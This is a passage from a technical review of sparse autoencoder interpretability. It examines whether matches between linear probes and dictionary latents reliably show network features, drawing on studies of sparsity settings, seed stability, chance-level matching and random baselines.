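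A cosine threshold can miss this kind of collapse. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a probe along the banana direction has a cosine of 1 with a banana latent and 0.89 with the fruit latent that replaces it. The probe would pass a threshold of 0.7 on both sides of the boundary, and so would the probes for apple and pear.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and residual scale. In all 30, the penalty at which the parent latent had the lower loss on at least half of the relevant samples was within 15% of the prediction. This test was easy to pass because it compared the same two losses the formula was derived from, without training any SAEs. They also trained TopK SAEs, and in 12 of 16 combinations the switch happened close to the predicted point. The other four combinations all had 16 children, and their SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents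 for the residuals.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used published dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. In their preregistered test, they measured how often members of a family shared a strongest latent. The theory predicted less sharing in families with a higher critical penalty, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41. They attribute much of this result to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance.

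They then developed another measure, which compares how well the decoder columns match a family's shared direction and its members' own directions. Its correlation with the critical penalty was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families they had set aside, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, so the pattern is probably real, but it is weak evidence about the boundary. The estimate of the critical penalty used the family's total size instead of the number of members active together. After controlling for size, the estimate mainly reflects how much the members differ, and almost any theory would predict that the decoder columns match the shared direction better when the members are similar. The test also compared families within a dictionary, so it doesn't show what happens to one family when the sparsity changes.

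Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging can't explain their results because the relevant latents' encoder and decoder directions are similar, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging affects both directions alike, so this similarity doesn't rule it out.

### Looking for the right L0

If a wrong L0 mixes features, the mixing should make latents more similar to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine between decoder columns. For $h$ latents, this is

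$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of 0. If each also contains a third feature with weight $\gamma$, their cosine becomes $\gamma^2$. In the example with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with the accuracy of k-sparse probes on more than a hundred tasks. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the probes were most accurate near that point. Most of the open dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100. The ready-made Gemma 3 dictionaries, with L0 settings of 10, 50 and 150, would also be too sparse if Gemma 3 resembles Gemma 2 in this respect.

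The method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. At one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, it was about 7.6 instead of 11, and hedging remained even at that value.

One L0 may not suit every latent. In a Gemma dictionary with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were cleaner than at an L0 of 200, while others fired too often. This would fit the first-letter results, where the best L0 varied by letter and was usually well below 200. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because they come from different dictionaries, and because a k-sparse probe can combine several imperfect latents while the first-letter test used only one. There is a principled reason to avoid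 a very low L0, but no known value is right for every concept.

### Carrying a match over to another L0

For first letters, a latent similar to the probe usually stood out at any L0, but its precision and recall changed with L0. A researcher who finds a match at an L0 of 50 can reasonably expect to find a similar direction at 100, at least for a concept as simple as a first letter, but the latent may fire on different examples. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the related result that similar decoder directions in two dictionaries do not establish that their latents fire on the same inputs.

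Matches at several L0 settings are also weaker evidence than they appear. The dictionaries learn from the same activations, so a pair of features that usually occur together can distort all of them and the probe. How much a mismatch counts against the probe depends more on the setting. If L0 is far too low, even a real feature may have no clean latent, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the probe. A mismatch at an L0 near 200 in Gemma 2 would be stronger evidence, although splitting or absorption could still be responsible.

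## What changes when only the random seed changes

Changing the random seed changes only the starting weights, whereas changing the width or L0 changes the training problem itself, so we would expect some latents to change with it. This makes seeds the cleanest test of premise 3. If the latent that matches a probe disappears under another seed, its absence can't be due to a change in the network or the concept.

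### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, starting from different weights. They matched the latents in each pair using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine, once for the decoder columns and once for the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared only if it had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart in both matchings. Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

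The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest latent under another seed fired on fragments of words and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to it.

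Wider dictionaries shared fewer latents across seeds, and so did dictionaries with a higher L0. The L0 result suggests that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption is more common in sparser dictionaries, so if it were the main cause, raising L0 should have increased the overlap. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity.

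Longer training increased the overlap, and so did more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. The 29% may overstate the overlap between different seeds, because two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights.

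### Latents that nearly always return and latents that nearly never do

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, measures stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, changing only the starting weights. For a latent with decoder column $d_i$ in one dictionary, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 that contain a similar column:

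$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\, \cos\bigl(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\bigr) \geq 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

The average probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Most were close to 1, and a smaller group was close to 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these cut-offs, 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and more than a third were in between.

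Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The two groups also tended to respond to different things. An unstable latent might fire on words that start with "Tor", and a stable one on reflexive pronouns or phrases like "so as to". A language model's descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% and 32%. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart 88% of the time. The split isn't perfect, since one stable latent fires on words that start with L.

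Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of deleting stable latents with that of deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though four unstable latents fire more often in total than one stable latent (0.72% of tokens against 0.44%).

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) also reports that rarer latents are less reproducible across seeds. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between paired latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. A latent for a rare concept such as harmful intent may therefore be much less reproducible than the average of 0.75 suggests.

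### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

The average reappearance probability is also the share of latents that a typical second run reproduces, so the two headline figures measure similar things. They come from different models and dictionary widths, with 131,000 latents for Llama and 16,384 for GPT-2. Since overlap falls with width, the difference in width probably explains part of the gap.

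The matching rules differ in two ways. First, Paulo and Belrose allow each latent one partner, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same one. Both groups tried the other's approach and got nearly the same matches, so this difference hardly matters. The second difference, whether encoder rows must also agree, can matter a lot. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that in dictionaries for images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent from another seed, but under 2% passed the stricter rule. Nobody has changed the model, width and matching rule one at a time between the two studies, so we can't say how much each contributes to the difference in their results.

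The type of dictionary also makes a difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose, but Song and colleagues found a higher average cosine between paired latents in TopK dictionaries (about 0.80) than in L1 dictionaries. This may be because their average includes latents that almost never fire, which were more common in their L1 dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe the conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* but do not resolve it.

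Latents from different seeds may affect the network differently even when they match by a strict criterion. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, by Li, tests this in two vision models. Li removed a latent's contribution and, separately, the contribution of its match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but at one layer 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines that high failed.

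### Subspaces that recur when their latents do not

An unstable latent may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of the activation space. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the algebra for a linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, and let $Q$ rotate them within it, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

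$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

and both sets of columns give the same reconstruction. A linear probe that uses all the latents works equally well before and after the rotation. But a concept that one latent carried before may be spread over several afterwards.

A sparsity penalty is usually lower for some orientations of the latents than for others. But if the activations take every direction in the subspace equally often, the average penalty can be the same for every orientation. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and a dictionary has three latents in the circle's plane, 120° apart. Any point in the plane is a combination of its two nearest latents, so the reconstruction is exact. Rotating all three latents together changes neither the reconstruction nor the average penalty, so the random seed determines their orientation.

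If a probe has length 1 and its projection onto this plane has length 0.9 and points along 0°, its cosine with a latent is 0.9 times the cosine of the latent's angle from 0°.

| Seed | Latents at | Highest cosine with the probe | Match at 0.7? | Length of probe's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120°, 240° | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 |
| B | 30°, 150°, 270° | 0.78 | Yes | 0.90 |
| C | 60°, 180°, 300° | 0.45 | No | 0.90 |

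The network and the probe are the same in all three rows. If every orientation is equally likely, the probe matches a latent with about 65% of seeds. The chance that a randomly oriented latent has a cosine above 0.7 with a given direction falls from 25% in a plane to less than 1% in ten dimensions. This could explain why some latents almost never reappear across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but latents for the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The plane recurred much more reliably than the latents in it.

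In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one dictionary span a subspace that captures the unstable latents of other dictionaries almost as well as their own subspaces do. But this subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the latents spread over, is about 60% of the full space's dimension, compared with 80% for stable latents. Part of that difference may arise because there are only a fifth as many unstable latents. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so a probe's large projection onto it is little evidence of anything. A recurring subspace would have to be much smaller, like the plane in the example, for a large projection to be informative.

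Li's results also show a limit of comparing subspaces. For pairs with a low encoder or decoder cosine, Li tried to imitate the first latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary. This worked for at most 11 pairs per setting, out of between 544 and 2,048. That doesn't rule out recurring subspaces, because imitation also fails in the circle example, where the two dictionaries share a plane exactly. The best weighted sum of seed C's contributions leaves about 64% of the squared size of a seed A latent's contribution unexplained, because the latents fire on different arcs. Two dictionaries can therefore share a subspace without sharing any latent that a researcher could remove to the same effect.

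### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. For TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, the share of working latents that met the strict rule across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. At an L0 of 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 still worked, so the number that met the rule rose by a smaller factor, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents would give similar results, but they didn't train one.

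Steering success also rose with the penalty, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. These rates include only latents for which a language model could write a valid description. It could do so for all 300 sampled latents without the penalty, but for only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the rate with the penalty would be 8%.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, using an L1 penalty. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage that L1 causes, before updating the decoder. The motivation is that an ordinary encoder has to estimate the code in one step, and its errors may lead different runs to different dictionaries.

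Across 36 settings in two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's average decoder cosine similarity between seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between activations was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure. The search increases the compute needed for training, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

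The third approach combines dictionaries after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Probes limited to a single latent became more accurate, rising from 0.656 to 0.673, while scores on two tests of targeted edits fell slightly. Pooling favours latents that reappear often across seeds, so it may discard the rare ones that a safety researcher wants. During the further training, some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

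### Whether a more consistent dictionary is a truer one

Consistency between seeds does carry some information. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable across seeds, although a language model could still write descriptions that predicted when many of the latents fired.

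But runs can agree more without being more accurate if they share a starting point. Archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder column as a mixture of typical activations, looked unusually stable in earlier work, but Brzozowski and Chung showed that every run had started with the same decoder. When they gave the runs different starting decoders, the average distance between dictionaries (1 minus the cosine) fell from 0.88 to only 0.35 during training, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries, because the archetypal design slowed convergence. Gemma Scope's dictionaries also all used one seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers, so a match that recurs in several of them does not test premise 3.

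Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement, because repeating a few easily learned directions makes it easier to find a match for each latent. On one vision model, removing ConSDL's penalty on similar latents raised the decoder cosine between seeds from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates.

A more basic problem is that runs with different seeds all minimize the same loss. If absorption lowers that loss, every run can learn the same "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Agreement between seeds makes it less likely that a latent is an accident of initialization, but it doesn't rule out errors that lower the loss.

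Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong, either. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on data with 80 known features. The average cosine was 0.95 between true features and their best-matching latents, but only 0.77 between the latents of different runs. Each run had found the features, but the spare latents differed between runs.

### Probe directions vary too

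A mismatch can also come from the probe. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given training set, so most of the variation between probes should come from the choice of examples. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten toxicity probes, each trained on a different set of 500 examples, whose average pairwise cosine similarity was only 0.25. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that a probe's weights vary with the questions in its training set, but the direction along which the two classes differ is stable.

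Suppose each toxicity probe is a shared direction plus independent noise. If two probes have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with the shared direction. A latent that pointed exactly along the shared direction would then fail a threshold of 0.7 with each of the ten probes, but it would pass with their average, where its cosine would be 0.88.

Some of this variation has little effect on what the probes detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version of the cosine weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

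$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary barely affect it. It almost perfectly predicted how well truth probes trained on one kind of statement worked on another ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the ordinary cosine did much worse ($R^2 = 0.56$). A probe and an encoder row can likewise have a low cosine and still give nearly the same scores.

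## How often a match would appear by chance

Premise 4 of the matching argument is that a probe would be unlikely to match a latent if the probe's concept were not a feature of the network. The usual defence is that unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But researchers compare a probe with thousands of latents and keep the best match, and neither the probe nor the latents point in random directions.

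### The best of many random directions

Take a fixed probe direction in $d$ dimensions and a latent with a random direction. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Much higher cosines are extremely rare. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the bound

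$$P(\cos \geq t) \leq e^{-dt^2/2}.$$

With $m$ random latents, the expected number that reach a cosine of $t$ is at most $m$ times this. The product falls to 1 at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}},$$

which is a slightly high estimate of the cosine between the probe and its nearest latent. It gives 0.09 for 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions and 0.11 for a million. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the full distributions of such extreme angles.

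At a threshold of 0.7, the bound on the probability of a chance match is below $10^{-245}$ for each latent, so no dictionary of feasible size would match a random probe this way.

Comparisons between seeds also have a chance level. Liu calculates it in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* for the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart in another dictionary. In a small network with 128 dimensions, trained TopK dictionaries levelled off at an average of 0.73, only 2.4 times the chance level of about 0.30. Dictionaries for the language model Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

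In the small network, reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports decoder similarity within 1.5% of chance in dictionaries whose reconstruction looked converged. If a probe matches no feature in such a dictionary, that is very weak evidence against the probe.

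### Activations that crowd into few dimensions

The estimate above treats all directions as equally likely. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and both probes and dictionaries learn from activations, so their directions may lean the same way. If two directions come independently from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, their typical squared cosine is roughly

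$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}$$

instead of $1/d$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If the activations varied equally along $k$ axes and not at all along the rest, this would be $1/k$. A random direction would then typically find a match at 0.7 among 16,384 latents only if $k$ were about 23 or less.

A single dominant axis can make chance matches more common. Suppose that half of the variance lies along one axis and the rest is spread evenly over 2,303 others. About 30% of directions drawn from this distribution would have a cosine above 0.7 with at least one of 16,384 latents drawn from it. Most of them would match the same few latents, which point almost exactly along the dominant axis. This might explain why Bal found one latent that was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts.

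### Choosing a latent after seeing the labels

Researchers sometimes choose the latent whose activations best predict the labels instead of the one with the highest cosine. Chance can raise this score much more than it raises the cosine. Suppose the positive and negative examples form two round clouds of equal size, with centres ten standard deviations apart. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the line between the centres, so the centres are about one standard deviation apart along that direction. A cut-off halfway between them classifies 69% of the examples correctly, even though the direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

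Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured this effect in two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for the latents whose firing best predicted it and recorded the F1 score. Even an untrained SAE with random weights scored steadily higher as its width grew from 128 to 4,096, because there were more latents to choose from. They therefore subtract its score:

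$$\text{corrected score} = F_1(\text{trained SAE}) - F_1(\text{untrained SAE of the same width}).$$

For the bird photographs, the corrected score peaked at different widths for different designs, but at the same widths in both image models:

| Design | Width with the highest corrected score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 |
| BatchTopK | 512 |
| TopK | 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 (the largest tested) |

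These results are for matches using up to three latents per attribute. With only one, the JumpReLU score for CLIP fell slowly as width grew. For the everyday scenes, CLIP scores mostly levelled off between 512 and 2,048 latents. So trained dictionaries match attributes better than chance, but a better match in a wider dictionary may be partly due to having more latents to choose from. The best widths for these image models probably don't apply to language models, whose dictionaries are much larger.

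### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary can score if training cannot freely choose its directions or when its latents fire. They trained three handicapped versions of ordinary SAEs:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder columns stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, but the firing thresholds and the decoder columns learn.
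- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each decoder column can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of the best single latent, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
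|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

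The interpretability test had a language model use short descriptions of the latents to predict which texts activated them. The model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. For the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs on these tests. However, the best probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the best editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every test. Across three layers in two models, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At two of the three layers, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

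It is also debatable whether the Soft-Frozen Decoder is a fair random baseline. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Among 73,728 latents, one will start slightly closer than perpendicular to any given feature and can reach about 0.68, almost enough to pass the usual threshold. Training can therefore still learn useful directions. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which lowers the maximum to about 0.4, the dictionary still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. Those scores are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

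Cosine comparison is a stricter test than label prediction. In a Frozen Decoder with evenly distributed random directions, the column nearest to an unrelated probe would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it, however well the decoder's latents predicted the labels.

Two Frozen Decoders would agree with each other only at the chance level, because their columns are random. The trained Pythia-410M dictionaries that Liu compared reached more than four times that level.

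*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) also found that a trained dictionary beat a random one of the same width and sparsity, though the margin varied widely. The trained dictionary scored 0.478 against 0.317 on a matching task with C++ code, but only 0.485 against 0.471 on a matching task with Python.

The strongest evidence against trained dictionaries comes from artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK found only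 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

This was a hard test, because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere heavily. The chance cosine is 0.40, about four times that in the Gemma dictionaries. But TopK's near-perfect result shows the data contained enough information to find the features. If dictionaries for language models also miss most rare features, a mismatch is weak evidence against a probe for a rare concept like harmful intent.

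Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test for chance is to train the dictionary normally but randomize the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they randomized all the weights, and in one they randomized all the weights except the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

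Descriptions of the latents predicted their activity about as well in the randomized networks as in the trained ones, and much better than in the control. Standard reconstruction measures were also broadly similar.

One likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If an input is $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$, with only a few non-zero strengths $z_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

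$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W a_i).$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so they are still sparse. An SAE can find this structure even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these steps may make the activations even sparser.

Critics mostly blamed the interpretability score. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that a latent that fires on a single token is the easiest to describe, and that the sampled latents from the random network all did this. The discussion also quotes a similar test from Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs. In a one-layer model with random weights, the researchers found latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded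 that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

Heap and colleagues' measurements support this. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomized networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that SAEs have learned something about trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing about them.

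### Regularities of the data and features that the network uses

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the word "short" on a randomized network. Every occurrence of the word enters the network as the same vector, so the probe can easily learn a direction that separates it from other words. A dictionary latent may have nearly the same direction. The match would not be a coincidence, because both directions reflect a real regularity in the text, but no later layer has learned to use that regularity.

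This can also happen with more abstract concepts in a trained network. Klotz and colleagues matched a latent to the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, and one contained no visible ball. A probe trained on similar photographs could also learn to detect tennis scenes and match this latent.

To separate a concept from its usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for example by removing an object from a scene. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. The test clearly distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones, which scored near zero. But for TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the score on this test peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, while the corrected matching score kept rising up to 2,048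 latents. The correction subtracts the score of an untrained SAE, which removes the advantage of having more random latents to choose from, but not the correlations that a trained SAE learns from the data.

Even this test shows only that a latent responds to the attribute. Showing that the network uses the direction requires an intervention like the one Chanin and colleagues made for "short".

If $F$ means that the network uses the concept, shared regularities therefore contribute much more to $P(M \mid \text{not } F)$ than random geometry. In the earlier example, $P(M \mid \text{not } F)$ was 0.05 and a match multiplied the odds of $F$ by 18. If 40% of concepts that the network doesn't use still matched a latent because they follow regularities in the text, a match would multiply the odds by only 2.25. For harmful intent, one such regularity is the vocabulary of harmful requests. A probe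 and a latent could match closely because both detect words about weapons, without either detecting the user's intent.

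## Is there a natural set of features to find?

The matching argument depends on the assumption that a network has definite features for a dictionary to find. Because latents change with width, sparsity and seed, some researchers doubt that a natural set of features exists. Others think one does, but that most dictionaries are too small or too sparse to recover it. They disagree partly because they use "natural" in different senses, of which there are at least three.

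### Three senses of "natural"

A feature may be natural because later layers of the network compute with its direction. A set of features may be natural because it gives the most compact code for the activations, with few latents in total and few active on any one input. SAEs are trained to find such a code. A feature may also be natural because people recognise what its examples have in common. Probing starts from this last sense, because somebody has to label the examples.

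A concept can be recognisable to people and economical to encode without being a unit that the network uses, even when a probe and a latent match perfectly. Suppose a network answers messages sent to a shop. It stores "asks for a refund" along $f_1$ and "angry" along a perpendicular direction $f_2$, each at strength 0 or 1. Later layers use $f_1$ to choose a form and $f_2$ to set the tone of the reply. The shop's staff label a message "escalate" if it has both properties. If the properties are independent and each occurs in half of the messages, a difference-of-means probe for "escalate" points along $f_1 + f_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each property and one for the combination can represent every message with at most one active latent, so a sparsity penalty favours it over a dictionary with only the two property latents. The probe then has a cosine of 1 with the combined latent,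 but no later layer treats the combination as a unit. A crude intervention might not reveal this, because changing the activation along $f_1 + f_2$ changes both the form and the tone.

In real networks, too, the features that people look for or that an SAE learns can differ from the ones the network uses. The Othello network used "my piece", while people first looked for "white piece". An SAE trained on another network had hundreds of latents along a direction that mattered for reconstruction but barely affected the network's output.

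Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates the linear representation hypothesis from a stronger theory behind the search for features. The distinction matters because a network could store thousands of variables as directions even if there is no single complete list of them.

### What "not canonical" rules out

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their stitching experiments suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAEs suggest that the latents of large dictionaries are often not atomic. They conclude that no single width gives a canonical set, but they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

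"Not canonical" describes a whole set of latents, and it can be true because of only a few of them. If two dictionaries with 10,000 latents each agree on 9,000 and differ on the rest, the method has found 9,000 directions twice, even though it has not found a unique set. In the smallest pair of dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, 879 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had a counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also show two matching latents, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, that fire strongly on the same inputs and make similar next words more likely.

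Because a dictionary's latents are not a canonical set of features, the lack of a matching latent doesn't show that the network lacks the feature, since that conclusion would require a complete dictionary. A single matching latent also doesn't show that the feature is indivisible. A particular latent could still recur in almost every dictionary and be good evidence of something stable in the activations.

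Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so reconstruction error cannot identify the meaningful one. For image models, they suggest checking whether non-negative combinations of a few latents can reconstruct directions learned from human labels, which they treat as only a partial reference. This is a sensible way to find a dictionary that is natural to people, but a researcher who picks a dictionary because it contains labelled concepts can't then use it as independent evidence for a probe trained on the same labels.

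### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg made the case for a natural set in the economical sense. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from a postulate: every activation is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

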